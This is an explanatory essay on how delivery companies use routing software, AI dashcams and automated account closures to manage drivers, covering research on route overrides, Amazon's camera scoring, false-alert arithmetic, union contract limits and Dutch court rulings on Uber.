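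On one route, the driver visited the zones of one group in the order 1, 2, 3 and those of the next group in the order 3, 2, 1. Shao and Cheng see the habit of finishing a zone before moving on as strong evidence of what drivers prefer. Cook and colleagues think the overall shape of the routes probably comes from Amazon's algorithms, with drivers making smaller changes. Their reading seems more likely, because the order looks more like methodical planning than memories of where to park, though a driver working through a neighbourhood could also follow the zone numbers. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that without the proposed routes they cannot tell how much of the pattern is the drivers' own.

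*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (Mesa, Montoya and colleagues, 2024) describes the same 177-minute route as the driver's in one place and as Amazon's plan in another. Their solver found a 172-minute route for those stops, and a compromise of 174.5 minutes that was closer to the 177-minute route. It is therefore unclear whether the compromise's extra two and a half minutes reflect the driver's knowledge or Amazon's loading rules.

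A high quality grade also does not show that a driver improved the planned route, because the driver may have followed it exactly. Shao and Cheng say that drivers rated the routes, but Merchán and colleagues, who include the Amazon staff behind the data, say that the grades came from an analysis of route quality, delivery defects and other measures related to driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. The data do not identify drivers, so researchers cannot compare new drivers with experienced ones.

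The contest also scored programs on how closely their routes resembled past ones, and the scoring involved no test drives. The results showed that programs can imitate the order of drivers' stops quite well, which is useful to a company that wants to issue plans its drivers will accept. They did not show whether the drivers' changes had saved time or prevented failed deliveries.

### Couriers in Shanghai

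Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, tried to estimate the losses from couriers' choices. They used six months of public data from Cainiao, a Chinese logistics company, covering 1.48 million deliveries by 1,733 couriers in Shanghai. They did not know what route, if any, the couriers had seen on their phones, so they built their own benchmark.

They took road distances from OpenStreetMap and trained a model on about 750,000 past trips to predict speed from the location, hour and day of the week. The predicted speeds allow for the time spent handing over a parcel. They used these speeds to calculate the quickest order for the remaining stops, and recalculated it after every delivery. They split a courier's day into separate routes wherever there was a gap of at least two hours, and kept only routes with 3 to 19 stops because longer ones took too long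 to solve exactly. This left 54,390 routes, all with far fewer stops than a typical Amazon van's route.

Couriers went to the benchmark's next stop 47% of the time. They did so 65% of the time with two parcels left, when choosing at random would give 50%, and less than 30% of the time with 14 or more. These percentages measure agreement with the researchers' route, so a courier who followed a different plan would count as departing from it. But the paper cites a 2018 study by Li and Phillips in which 75% of deliveries did not follow the prescribed order, so large departures from real plans are plausible too.

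Distance explained the choices better than any other factor in the model. Couriers tended to choose a nearby stop, even when a longer trip now would have shortened the whole route. They did this more when many parcels remained and during the evening rush hour. The benchmark stop lost its advantage over another stop once it was about 37% farther away in both distance and time.

To estimate the cost, the researchers calculated two ratios for each route:

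R = predicted time for the courier's order / predicted time for the benchmark order

T = actual time for the courier's order / predicted time for the courier's order

The median R was 1.54, meaning that the order a courier chose was typically predicted to take 54% longer than the benchmark. The median T was 1.51, so couriers also typically took 51% longer than predicted for the order they chose. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that departures are usually harmful.

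The 54% can't be taken at face value, because the benchmark is the order with the lowest predicted time. Nearly every other order has to look worse on the same predictions, whatever the courier knew. The paper reports that 6.2% of routes beat the benchmark and treats this mainly as a sign that morning predictions are imperfect, but that count includes ties, and some of those couriers may simply have followed the benchmark order.

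The second ratio is more informative. If couriers were choosing longer routes to avoid traffic jams, those routes should have been faster than the model predicted. The researchers found no correlation between R and T, so there is little sign that couriers in general knew more about traffic than the model captured. They could still have known things about customers or packages, which the data did not include. A courier who went back to a shop after it opened would only appear slow, and a lunch break of less than two hours would count as travel time.

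Experience made little difference to the typical choice of route. Couriers with more than 11 days' experience had a median R of 1.54, against 1.55 for newer ones, though their mean was lower, at 1.83 against 2.25. The experienced couriers seem mainly to have avoided the occasional very bad route.

### Overrides in other kinds of work

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul review research on the same problem in warehouses, shops and hospitals. Sun and colleagues (2022) found two reasons why packers in Alibaba's warehouses rejected the box size that the software recommended. Sometimes the software lacked information that the packer had, and its solution was impossible to carry out. At other times the recommended box would have worked, but using it took more effort.

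The distinction applies well to delivery. A driver who postpones a delivery because the building is locked is correcting the plan with a fact it lacks. But if drivers go to the nearest stop because the whole route is too complicated to think through, they are acting more like a packer who reaches for a bigger box. This may be an understandable way to get through a long shift, but there is no reason to expect it to save time.

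In most of the reviewed studies, people who departed from recommendations did worse. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants in the car industry reduced profits when they overrode data-driven decisions. Ibanez and colleagues (2018) found that radiologists who changed the assigned order of their work, often by doing quick tasks first, were less productive. More experienced radiologists changed the order more often but were still more productive, possibly because they chose better moments to change it or because they were faster at everything.

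There are exceptions. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) found that managers changed automatic stock orders to account for operational factors that the software left out. In a field experiment by Kawaguchi (2021), workers who stocked vending machines often ignored advice on what to put in them, and performance did not suffer. They followed the advice more often once the software took into account their own beliefs about what would sell.

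These cases suggest that a planner can tell the two kinds of override apart by adding the missing fact to the software and seeing whether drivers stop overriding the route. If several drivers postpone the stop at the same apartment complex, then follow the plan once the planner enters the complex's opening hours, they were probably right to postpone it. If they keep postponing it, either the planner has missed another fact or the drivers are acting out of habit.

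### What a departure can cost the driver

Drivers also have to consider how the company will judge a change. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023) say in *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* that most drivers follow large parts of the planned route, and that companies pay them by the package, which gives them a reason to finish quickly. If so, drivers already bear some of the cost of a bad detour. A driver whose rating depends on following the plan has a reason to stick to it even when it is slower.

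UPS requires its drivers to follow ORION's routes. Amazon lets British Flex drivers make some changes but measures how closely they follow the plan. In the rules described here, neither company clearly promises that a sensible change to the route won't count against the driver.

If a company scores compliance, the score depends heavily on the method of counting. Suppose a plan has ten stops, and the driver leaves the first until last because its gate is locked. A position-by-position comparison with the original plan would count all ten stops as out of place. If the software instead recalculates the route after each delivery, as the Shanghai researchers did, it might count one or two departures. The driver made only one decision, and neither count includes the reason for it.

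Delivery deadlines also limit the changes drivers can make, though perhaps less than one would expect. In Amazon's 2018 data, only about 19 of the 239 packages on an average route had a time window. Cook and colleagues calculated that the drivers' stop sequences missed 647 windows across 163,177 stops, while quick routes computed without regard to the windows missed about 700. Most parcels can therefore be delivered earlier or later in the day without breaking a promise to a customer, as long as they arrive before the shift ends.

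Returning a parcel is riskier for the driver. Neddra Lira's rating fell after she did so at Amazon's request. Flex drivers must also physically attempt every delivery. A driver who knows from experience that a gate will be locked at 5 a.m. still has to go there, and the failed attempt is recorded.

Amazon has a reason for such a rule. Arora and colleagues (2024) studied drivers who marked deliveries as failed without trying to make them. Drivers did this more often at addresses where earlier attempts had failed, where the customer was unlikely to complain, and where a delivery the next day was likely to succeed. A customer who waited at home for nothing has a fair complaint, but knowing about earlier failures at an address is also the kind of knowledge that makes a driver's judgment useful. A better rule would let the driver report the obstacle before going, and have someone at the station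 check it and move the parcel.

### Enforcing the plan or leaving it to the driver

The best argument for enforcing the plan is that a driver sees only one part of the operation. Shao and Cheng point out that changing the order of stops can increase fuel use and delivery time, and can conflict with the order in which workers packed the van. A driver who saves five minutes on the road may then spend ten looking for parcels. The Shanghai study adds some evidence that people are poor at ordering many stops in their heads, though it probably overstates the losses. Even small losses add up for a company with thousands of vans.

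If a company requires drivers to follow its route, however, the planner is responsible when a parcel arrives late because of the order of stops. The company should not mark the driver down for the delay, because the driver was not allowed to change the order to prevent it.

The argument for discretion is that the driver, unlike the planner, is on the scene. If drivers must wait for permission to change the route, the wait may use up the time the change would have saved. According to the same review, Mao and colleagues (2019) found that drivers with more experience or local knowledge delivered faster. This makes the drivers' knowledge hard to dismiss, though it does not prove that their changes to the route were the cause.

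On balance, the evidence favours keeping the computed order as the default and letting drivers depart from it without penalty when they can give a specific reason, such as a locked gate or a blocked street. An experiment could test this by letting some drivers reorder their stops, holding others to the plan, and comparing failed deliveries as well as hours. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul propose testing a different design, in which the app shows couriers only two or three possible next stops. That might prevent some poor choices, but couriers could not plan to reach a school before the children come out if the app hid that stop.

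Software can also help after the driver has made a change. Cook and colleagues' program produces a good order for a full van in less than a second on a laptop, and they believe it is fast enough for a driver's handheld device. A driver could report that a gate is locked until eight, get a new order for the remaining stops, and leave a record of the reason for the planner and anyone who later reviews a missed delivery. This would not have helped Stephen Normandin if the gates in Phoenix opened only after his block had ended, because no order of stops would have worked. Someone at the station would have had to move the parcel to a later block.

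## From camera alert to disciplinary mark

A delivery record seldom shows why a parcel came back to the station. A van's camera is more likely to capture the reason for an event. For example, a clip of the van following too closely may also show that another car had just cut in front of it. This helps the driver only if someone watches the clip before the event counts against him.

Amazon began fitting such cameras in its delivery vans in early 2021. Unlike Flex contractors, the van drivers work for small companies, called delivery service partners, that Amazon hires to deliver its parcels. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that by 2023 there were more than 3,000 of these companies, with about 275,000 drivers worldwide. Amazon does not employ the drivers, but it monitors them and gives each company a score.

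The Californian company Netradyne supplies the cameras, which it calls Driveri. Each has four lenses, which face the road, the two sides of the van and the driver. Amazon had installed them in more than half of its American delivery fleet by September 2021, and most of its vehicles now have one, according to Cybernews' *Workplace surveillance master Amazon rolls out smart delivery glasses for its drivers*.

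### What sets off an alert

The device records throughout the route, and its software looks for 16 kinds of behaviour without human involvement. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, listed some of them in 2021: tailgating, making a U-turn, driving without a seatbelt, blocking the camera, braking or accelerating hard, and appearing distracted or drowsy. For some of these, a robotic voice in the cab automatically warns the driver at once, with phrases such as "maintain safe distance".

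Motherboard, Vice's technology site, obtained an internal Amazon document that defines some of the events and reported on it in *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021, available in the AI Incident Database). A following-distance event occurs when the van is 0.6 seconds or less behind the vehicle in front, which is about 8 metres at 30 miles an hour. A car that moves into the gap can trigger an event before the van's driver has time to brake. Distraction events cover looking down, looking at a phone and talking on one. The software must infer these from images of the driver, which is presumably harder than measuring a gap.

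When the software detects an event, the device uploads the clip without anyone having to approve it. Drivers can also upload clips themselves, for example of another motorist's road rage. In an instructional video for delivery companies, which GeekWire described in 2021, Amazon presented the system as having no audio or live view. But a driver with two years in an Amazon van writes in Truthout's *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* that supervisors can watch through the camera at any moment. Amazon may have added a live view since 2021, or the driver may be mistaken.

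### Who can watch the clip

The clip goes to an online Netradyne interface that both Amazon and the delivery company can open. Amazon's privacy policy for the cameras restricts access within Amazon to people who need the information and allows Amazon to use the footage for employment decisions.

All these people may watch the clip, but GeekWire and Motherboard reported no rule requiring them to do so before the event counts. Stanley noticed this gap before most of the cameras were installed. He wrote that, ideally, a person would review the video and clear the driver, but outsiders did not know how often that would happen.

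Some owners of delivery companies watch the camera clips. One told staff, in a text message that a driver posted on Reddit, that they had just watched about 12 videos of someone not wearing a seatbelt. But an owner who decides from a clip that the driver did nothing wrong still has to dispute the event with Amazon by submitting a ticket through an automated portal. The owner probably knows the driver, and may know the junction, but depends on Amazon to correct the score. Amazon says its staff review appealed events.

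### From an event to a bonus or a sanction

Every week Amazon places each driver in one of four tiers, from "fantastic" down to "poor", much as it rates Flex drivers. The tier depends on several measures, including camera events, and Amazon combines the drivers' scores into a scorecard for their company. In the 2021 document, safety and compliance made up 40% of the company's score. To earn the top score, a company had to stay within limits such as these:

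| Measure | What counts as an event | Limit for "fantastic" |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | A gap of 0.6 seconds or less | 5 or fewer per 100 trips |
| Distraction | Looking down, looking at a phone, talking on a phone | Fewer than 5 per 100 routes |
| Signs and signals | Not stopping fully at a stop sign, an illegal U-turn, running a red light | 50 or fewer per 100 trips |

A red-light event counts as ten stop-sign events, so five red-light events in 100 trips use up the whole allowance. A computer can calculate the score from the event counts without anyone watching a clip.

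One owner told Motherboard that Amazon paid companies with a "fantastic" score an extra 15 cents per package. That would be $3,000 a week for a company that delivers 20,000 packages in that time. The companies use the money for vehicle repairs, support staff and drivers' bonuses. An owner in Washington state said that a company would go out of business without the extra money.

The delivery company employs the drivers, so it usually passes the consequences on to them. The owner who had watched the seatbelt videos told drivers that anyone with a Netradyne event of any kind would lose their incentive pay. A driver in Oklahoma said that an event at his company meant an angry phone call, and that managers would not hear an appeal unless the driver already had clear evidence. *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023) cites reporting by The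 Information that drivers could also lose their jobs over too many violations. None of these accounts mentions a rule that somebody must watch the footage before a driver loses a bonus or a job, though a sensible owner might well do so before firing a good driver.

The owner doesn't always benefit from reviewing alerts carefully. A false event lowers the company's score as much as a real one unless Amazon removes it, so the owner has a reason to want drivers who set off few alerts, whether or not the alerts are right. Several drivers told Motherboard that they adapted by stopping twice at stop signs, first at the sign for the camera and then farther on, where they could see the crossing traffic. Others covered the lenses with stickers, and some wore sunglasses so that the software would not treat their eye movements as distraction, as Jackson (2021) reports in *Amazon’s AI-Powered Cameras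 Punish Its Delivery Drivers*.

Amazon has since raised the scores that delivery companies need. *Change Change Change* (2025), an unofficial advice page for these companies, quotes Amazon's notice of the new thresholds, which took effect on 21 May 2025. The threshold for "Fantastic" rose from 61 to 70 out of 100, and the threshold for "Fantastic Plus", a higher tier, rose from 76 to 85. In October 2025, the weight of safety in the score rose from 42.4% to 44.8%. LMDmax, a consultancy, says a company should track violations involving seatbelts, speeding, distraction, following distance, and signs and signals.

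According to the advice page, measures such as seatbelts and stop signs each make up about 10% of the score. A company with full marks elsewhere can therefore score nothing on one of them and still reach Fantastic Plus with 90. Under the old thresholds, it could have scored nothing on two and kept the tier. The page's claim that companies no longer have any "wiggle room" is therefore slightly overstated. The limit of fewer than five distractions comes from the 2021 document, and Amazon may have changed it.

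### What drivers said in 2021, and what Amazon replied

Motherboard interviewed six drivers in several states and the Washington owner. Some of their complaints were about software recording things that had not happened. The Oklahoma driver said the cameras mistook yield signs for stop signs, and had a few times flagged a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. Other complaints were about correct measurements of events that were not the driver's fault. A driver in Los Angeles, whom Motherboard calls Derek, said that cars cut in front of him whenever he needed to turn right, which set off a loud spoken warning to keep his distance. A former driver in Alabama was flagged as distracted for checking his mirrors before changing lanes.

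Both groups contain false flags, but better software would mainly help with the first. Even a perfect measurement would put the gap in front of Derek's van at 0.6 seconds or less. To clear him, somebody would have to watch the few seconds before the event and have permission to discount the event.

Derek said he had tried to contest events without success. Another driver said his company emailed Amazon on his behalf, asking to see the images behind his flags, and got no response. Four drivers and the owner said that a company usually could not appeal a mistaken event. The owner added that the process was futile because there were so many events each week, reviewing them took so much work, and the chance of success was small.

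Amazon told Motherboard that a team of its employees manually reviews every event that a company appeals, so that erroneous events do not affect drivers or delivery companies. It told Insider much the same, according to Jackson. Even if the team reviews every appeal, a mistaken event that nobody appeals stays in the score and could still affect them. Amazon did not give the number of appeals or the share that succeeded. Some companies evidently did use the process. A driver quoted by Royle in 2023 described a colleague who got a distraction violation for scratching his beard, which the camera had mistaken for a phone call. She said "they disputed it", but did not say whether the dispute succeeded.

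Amazon also credited the cameras with improving safety. In 2021 it said that accidents had fallen by 48%, stop-sign and signal violations by 77%, and distracted driving by 75% since it installed them. In 2023 it told Fortune that the collision rate across its network was 35% lower. The two collision figures cover different periods and numbers of vans, so both may be right. But Amazon did not publish a comparison with similar vans without cameras, which would help separate the cameras' effect from that of other changes, such as new routes or better training.

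The fall in collisions is more convincing than the fall in distractions, because collisions are hard to hide, while the camera's count of distractions would also fall if drivers covered the lens. The drivers' complaints and Amazon's claim can both be correct. Spoken warnings throughout the day might make drivers more careful overall even if many of the warnings are wrong. The fall in collisions would then justify keeping the warnings in the cab, but it would not show that any particular driver deserved to lose a bonus.

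### How many flags are false

As of 2026, nobody outside the companies seems to have published a measurement of how often the cameras are wrong. The arithmetic of rare events gives some idea of what to expect. The two examples below use invented numbers.

Suppose a camera classifies 1,000 moments of driving, and 10 of them contain a real violation. The camera catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other moments:

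Real violations flagged = 0.90 × 10 = 9

False flags = 0.02 × 990 = 19.8

Share of flags that are correct = 9 / (9 + 19.8) = 31%

The camera produces about 29 flags, and a supervisor who issued a warning for each one would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time, even though the camera classified about 98% of the moments correctly. There are 99 ordinary moments for every violation, so the 2% of ordinary moments that the camera wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of violations that it catches. For 90% of the flags to be correct, the camera could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of ordinary moments.

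This makes advertised accuracy figures hard to interpret. Netradyne's *Exclusively for Amazon DSPs*, a sales page for delivery companies, gives the "accuracy of alerts" as about 99%. If that means 99 of every 100 alerts are correct, false flags are a small problem. If it means the software classifies 99% of all moments correctly, more than half of the alerts could be false. In the example, if the camera wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary moments instead of 2%, it would classify 98.9% of all moments correctly, but only 48% of its flags would be correct. The wording fits the first meaning better, but the figure is Netradyne's own, and the company may well count Derek's alerts as accurate, since the car in front really was too close.

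The second example concerns the bonus. Suppose a company's drivers are never distracted, but its cameras raise an average of 0.05 false distraction flags per route, or one in every 20 routes. In 100 routes, roughly a week's work for 20 drivers, the company can expect five. If the flags occur independently of each other, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible number:

P(5 or more) = 1 − e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 5²/2 + 5³/6 + 5⁴/24) = 56%

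So in any given week the company has a 56% chance of breaking the 2021 limit of fewer than five events, although no driver has done anything wrong. Its chance of staying within the limit four weeks in a row is about 4%. When the limit is this tight, even an imperfect review can make a large difference. If somebody watched the clips and removed half of the false flags before Amazon calculated the score, the weekly chance of breaking the limit would fall to 11%.

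In practice, false flags are probably not independent. A bush that hides a junction can cause a false flag for the same driver every day, so some companies would miss a limit nearly every week and others hardly ever. The example may also overstate the problem for Amazon's vans today. *Change Change Change* describes most delivery companies as adept at managing their safety scores, and delivery quality as the harder part. That would be surprising if false flags alone kept half of them from the top score. Perhaps the cameras have improved or drivers have learned to stop twice.

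Amazon bases a safety reward for the freight carriers in its Relay programme on collisions, which are easier to verify because they usually leave damage that somebody can inspect. It pays carriers two to five cents for each mile without a disqualifying collision, up to 400,000 miles. But collisions are rare, so a carrier may drive badly for a long time before it loses anything.

### Staff who watch before the supervisor does

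Some camera companies employ people to screen the clips, a practice older than Amazon's cameras. In 2017 the recorders made by Lytx, another American company, sent a clip of 12 or 20 seconds after a hard brake or a swerve. The mapping company HERE (2017) wrote that people at a review centre scored the clip and that the customer received it the next day with advice for coaching the driver. A supervisor who first learns of an event this way cannot act until someone has watched the clip.

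Solera, which sells a similar service, trains its analysts in a classroom for six to eight weeks to look for more than 80 things, and they then watch each video in full, according to Solera's *Fleet Safety*. At Motive, staff watch every clip of a possible collision, and managers see only the real accidents, which by the company's own figures make up 1% of the clips staff evaluate. This figure applies only to collisions, which are much rarer than missed stop signs, but it is an extreme case of the problem in the first example. Without the staff, managers would have to sort through the other 99% themselves or trust the software.

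Lytx says that its fatigue alerts, which include a professional review step, are 90% accurate, while other systems are less than 50% accurate, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. Review could plausibly produce a gain of that size. If a reviewer in the first example removed 90% of the false flags and wrongly cleared 5% of the real ones, the share of correct flags would rise from 31% to 81%. But Lytx is comparing its own product with its competitors', so the figures do not isolate the reviewers' contribution.

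All these companies have something to sell, and they mostly advertise the time they save managers. Fairness to drivers is a side effect, and it depends on the reviewers' instructions. An analyst who only has to check whether a van was within 0.6 seconds of the next vehicle will confirm Derek's event. The analyst will remove it only if the instructions also require deciding whether the driver could have avoided it.

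Under Lytx's *VEDR KI Disputes*, a contractor who delivers for FedEx has seven days from downloading an event to ask Lytx's review team to remove a flagged behaviour. Disputes about the contractor's compliance results go to FedEx, which answers within 14 days. The reviewer is outside the contractor's management, but the contractor files the dispute, so a driver whose employer doesn't file one may get no review.

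### Contracts that limit discipline from tracking data

UPS drivers in the United States have stronger protection, which their union, the Teamsters, negotiated. The current contract, the *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), runs until 31 July 2028. Its main rule on the subject begins, "No employee shall be disciplined based solely upon information received from GPS, telematics". Telematics means equipment that transmits a vehicle's location, speed and similar data. The rule also covers any later system that tracks employees' movements, but it does not protect employees who "engage in dishonesty". It applies to all employees and every kind of discipline, whereas the previous version protected only drivers, and only from discharge.

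Before UPS can discharge someone for any other violation, it has to confirm the violation "by direct observation or other corroborating evidence". A supervisor's report of seeing the driver without a seatbelt would meet this test, but another copy of the same sensor log presumably would not. For lesser penalties, the contract does not specify how much additional evidence UPS needs, so weak evidence might be enough.

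The contract also requires UPS to disable any recording by driver-facing cameras and to prove to the union on request that it has done so. UPS may use driver-facing sensors to sound alerts about distracted driving and to choose coaching topics during training and the first 30 days, but not at any stage of a disciplinary process. Teamsters Local 396's *UPS Contract Full Time Highlights* adds that UPS cannot use data from its forward-facing cameras for discipline. UPS can therefore keep the immediate warning, which may provide much of the safety benefit, without using it to discipline the driver.

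The agreement's exception for dishonesty is less clear-cut. *Technology & Discipline*, by Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a reform group within the union, criticized an earlier contract for letting UPS dismiss someone on this ground without corroboration. The current contract keeps the exception and defines dishonesty as an intentional act or omission meant to defraud the company. A driver is not dishonest merely for misremembering what the technology shows. That should help drivers, because location data can show where a van was but not what the driver intended. But a manager can still allege fraud, and the driver then has to fight the case without the corroboration rule.

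The other concerns warnings. UPS may not issue a warning notice based solely on tracking data unless it has first counselled the employee verbally about an identical infraction. This seems to allow a warning based on data alone the second time, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against any discipline on that basis. Local 396 reads the new language as preventing all such discipline, and the wording of the main rule supports that reading. A dispute could still go to a grievance panel or an arbitrator.

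The union's agreement with TForce Freight, a trucking company, has a similar clause with wider exceptions. As reproduced in Law Insider's *Computer Tracking Devices*, it allows discipline based on device data alone for dishonesty, conduct that puts others in imminent danger, or recklessness that causes a serious accident. An employer would understandably want to act quickly on dangerous driving, but a false flag would also do the driver the most harm in these cases.

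In Sweden, UPS uses cameras in a way its American contract would not allow. Arbetet's *UPS-förare övervakas av AI som sätter poäng* (2026) reports that the company began installing Lytx cameras there in 2025, facing both the road and the driver. Each alert adds points to the driver's score. A driver the newspaper calls Marie said the device goes off even when she looks left and right at a junction. Drivers with too many points have to meet a manager, who asks why they drove as they did and may put a trainer in the van with them. The meeting gives drivers a chance to explain before anything worse happens, but by then the system has already classed them as unsafe. The Swedish transport workers' union tried to stop the cameras through negotiations, and says UPS walked out. About 50 drivers have complained to the country's privacy authority. UPS, like Amazon, says its cameras are for road safety,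 so the difference between the two countries probably has more to do with what each union could obtain than with the cameras.

New York City and its employees' unions have agreed on another approach, which permits discipline from an alert alone but sets a high threshold for minor violations. The City of New York's *Telematics Alert and Disciplinary Matrix* (2026) allows a reprimand or worse for driving even once at 20 miles an hour or more over the limit. Speeding by 11 to 19 miles an hour normally brings at most a verbal warning, unless a driver does it 50 times a week in at least four weeks of a pilot period. Hard braking, which triggers an upload in Amazon's vans, never leads to discipline under the matrix. A written warning or discipline for a seatbelt violation requires alerts on three or more days in one week.

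Thresholds of this kind protect drivers well against random errors but do little against repeated ones. If a seatbelt sensor raised a false alert on 5% of days (another invented figure), a driver would have only about a 0.1% chance of three such days in a five-day week. A broken sensor that raises an alert every day reaches the threshold on the third day, and the matrix does not require anyone to inspect the buckle first. The driver can attach a written response to a counselling memo within ten days, and discipline beyond a memo or written warning must still go through the city's existing contractual and statutory procedures.

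## Dismissals and account closures issued by software

Human review matters more before a dismissal or account closure than before a warning. A driver who is warned can keep working while someone checks whether the alert was right, but a dismissal or closure usually stops the driver's pay at once. Companies tend to say that a person examined the case first. Courts and regulators have tested such statements in only a few cases, most thoroughly in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters.

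The European cases depend largely on a rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. With some exceptions, it bars a company from leaving a decision that seriously affects someone to a computer alone. The ban doesn't apply if a person played a meaningful part in the decision. Uber therefore had a strong interest in showing that its staff really reviewed account closures, and the drivers in showing that the review was a formality.

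### Two rulings in 2021

The first ruling went against Uber. Butler (2021) reported in *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process* that the App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, the group that obtained the Amazon Flex data, supported the five drivers. The drivers argued that Uber had accused them of fraud because its technology supplied mistaken information, and that it had never given them proper evidence. The Amsterdam District Court annulled "the automated decisions of the defendant", according to the translation quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

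This was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not take part. It helped the five drivers, but it is weak evidence of how Uber made its decisions because the court never heard Uber's side.

The judgment dates from 24 February 2021, according to Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch law blog, though the court did not publish it until April. On 11 March, the same court reached the opposite conclusion in a separate case, which Uber did contest. Four drivers had lost their accounts, again for alleged fraud. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, Uber said that its software only detected possible fraud and that a specialized team then investigated each signal, using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber said the team could close an account only if two of its employees agreed. The court accepted this explanation and found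 that people had played a meaningful part in the decisions.

A rule that two people must agree sounds like strong protection. Whether it is depends on how the two work. Suppose each employee fails to notice half of the false flags (an invented figure). If they examine the cases independently, both will miss the same false flag only a quarter of the time:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

If the second employee sees the first one's approval and adds another without checking the case, half of the false flags get through, as they would with a single reviewer. The written protocol can be the same whether the second employee does this or reviews the case independently. The District Court could not tell from Uber's description of the procedure alone which was closer to the truth.

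The court also ruled that month on Ola, a ride-hailing company with a similar app. In that case it did find a fully automated decision, and it ordered the company to explain the logic behind it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) note that no Dutch court had recognized a right to such an explanation before.

### The reversal of April 2023

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases, two against Uber and one against Ola. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the case about closed accounts. Uber had sent each of the four drivers a message saying that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only the message to the driver known as plaintiff 3 gave details of what the driver had supposedly done.

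Uber's defence was much the same as in 2021. Software called ERAF checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the operational risk team made the final decision. Their protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. The team worked in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

This time the court wanted evidence that the procedure had worked as described, and it found too little for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions. There was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or otherwise let them give their side. Uber also provided no examples or figures for drivers it had first warned and temporarily blocked, and whose cases then depended on a conversation with the risk team. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the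 team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", so it treated the three closures as fully automated and unlawful.

Plaintiff 3 lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court thought the interview made real human involvement plausible enough. Uber gave the same general account of its software and risk team for all four drivers, so it seems to have been the interview that made the difference.

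An interview is fairly good evidence of a real review. The driver may explain that a road was closed or that the passenger asked for a detour, which gives the reviewer something to check that wasn't in the original flag. But a manager can also hold an interview after deciding. BDK Advokati does not mention any finding that plaintiff 3's answers could have saved the account. A company might therefore be able to satisfy the court with a short phone call, though even that would help drivers who otherwise learn of the accusation from the closure message.

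The court found that Uber had failed to show that its staff in Kraków looked into the closures before approving them, which is weaker than finding that they did not. It was also ruling on how Uber made its decisions, so the three drivers' success does not prove that they were innocent. Still, Uber had the case files and an obvious reason to produce a few in which a reviewer had cleared a driver. It may have relied instead on the explanation that won in 2021, but more likely it had few good examples to offer.

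Secondary accounts of the judgment differ on its outcome. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side, confirms that the appeal overturned the earlier ruling on human review. WageIndicator's summary quotes the finding about a symbolic act but ends by reporting that every case involved meaningful human intervention, which was the 2021 result. It also lists the judgment as ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:796, while the references in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) suggest that the case with the losing driver is number 793.

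### What Uber had to tell the drivers

The three drivers also won the right to an explanation. Metikoš, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, reports that the companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. For example, Uber might have to tell a driver that detours and cancelled trips both counted, and that detours counted more, but not have to reveal the exact number that triggers a flag.

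Uber and Ola objected that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help cheats avoid detection. The concern is reasonable, since a driver who knows that the software flags three detours a week could stop at two. But the companies had refused to disclose anything, and the court held that a complete refusal was neither proportionate nor necessary, because partial information would help the drivers and still protect the companies' secrets.

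The court read the right to an explanation as covering only fully automated decisions. Plaintiff 3, whose case involved a person, therefore lost that claim too. Metikoš objects that software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes, and that the worker then has just as much interest in knowing how the software works. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

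His objection is persuasive. Plaintiff 3 lost the account after the same kind of software had raised a suspicion, and an interview does not tell a driver how that software works. Under the court's reading, a company that adds a real reviewer gives workers a better decision but has to tell them less about the flag that led to it. A worker who does not know what produced the flag will also find it harder to tell the reviewer what is wrong with it.

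On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not adequately complied with the ruling, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by the drivers' union ADCU. The penalty was for withholding the explanation, not for the dismissals themselves. The money was for two drivers, from Britain and Portugal, and a further €4,000 accrued for each additional day, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reports. At that rate, €584,000 corresponds to 146 days. Uber again relied on trade secrets and said that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

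### The Dutch fine of August 2026

A much larger case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organization, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000.

The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings, and blocked accounts without anyone looking at the case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low ratings. It describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. The list does not include permanent closures for fraud, which the Court of Appeal had examined.

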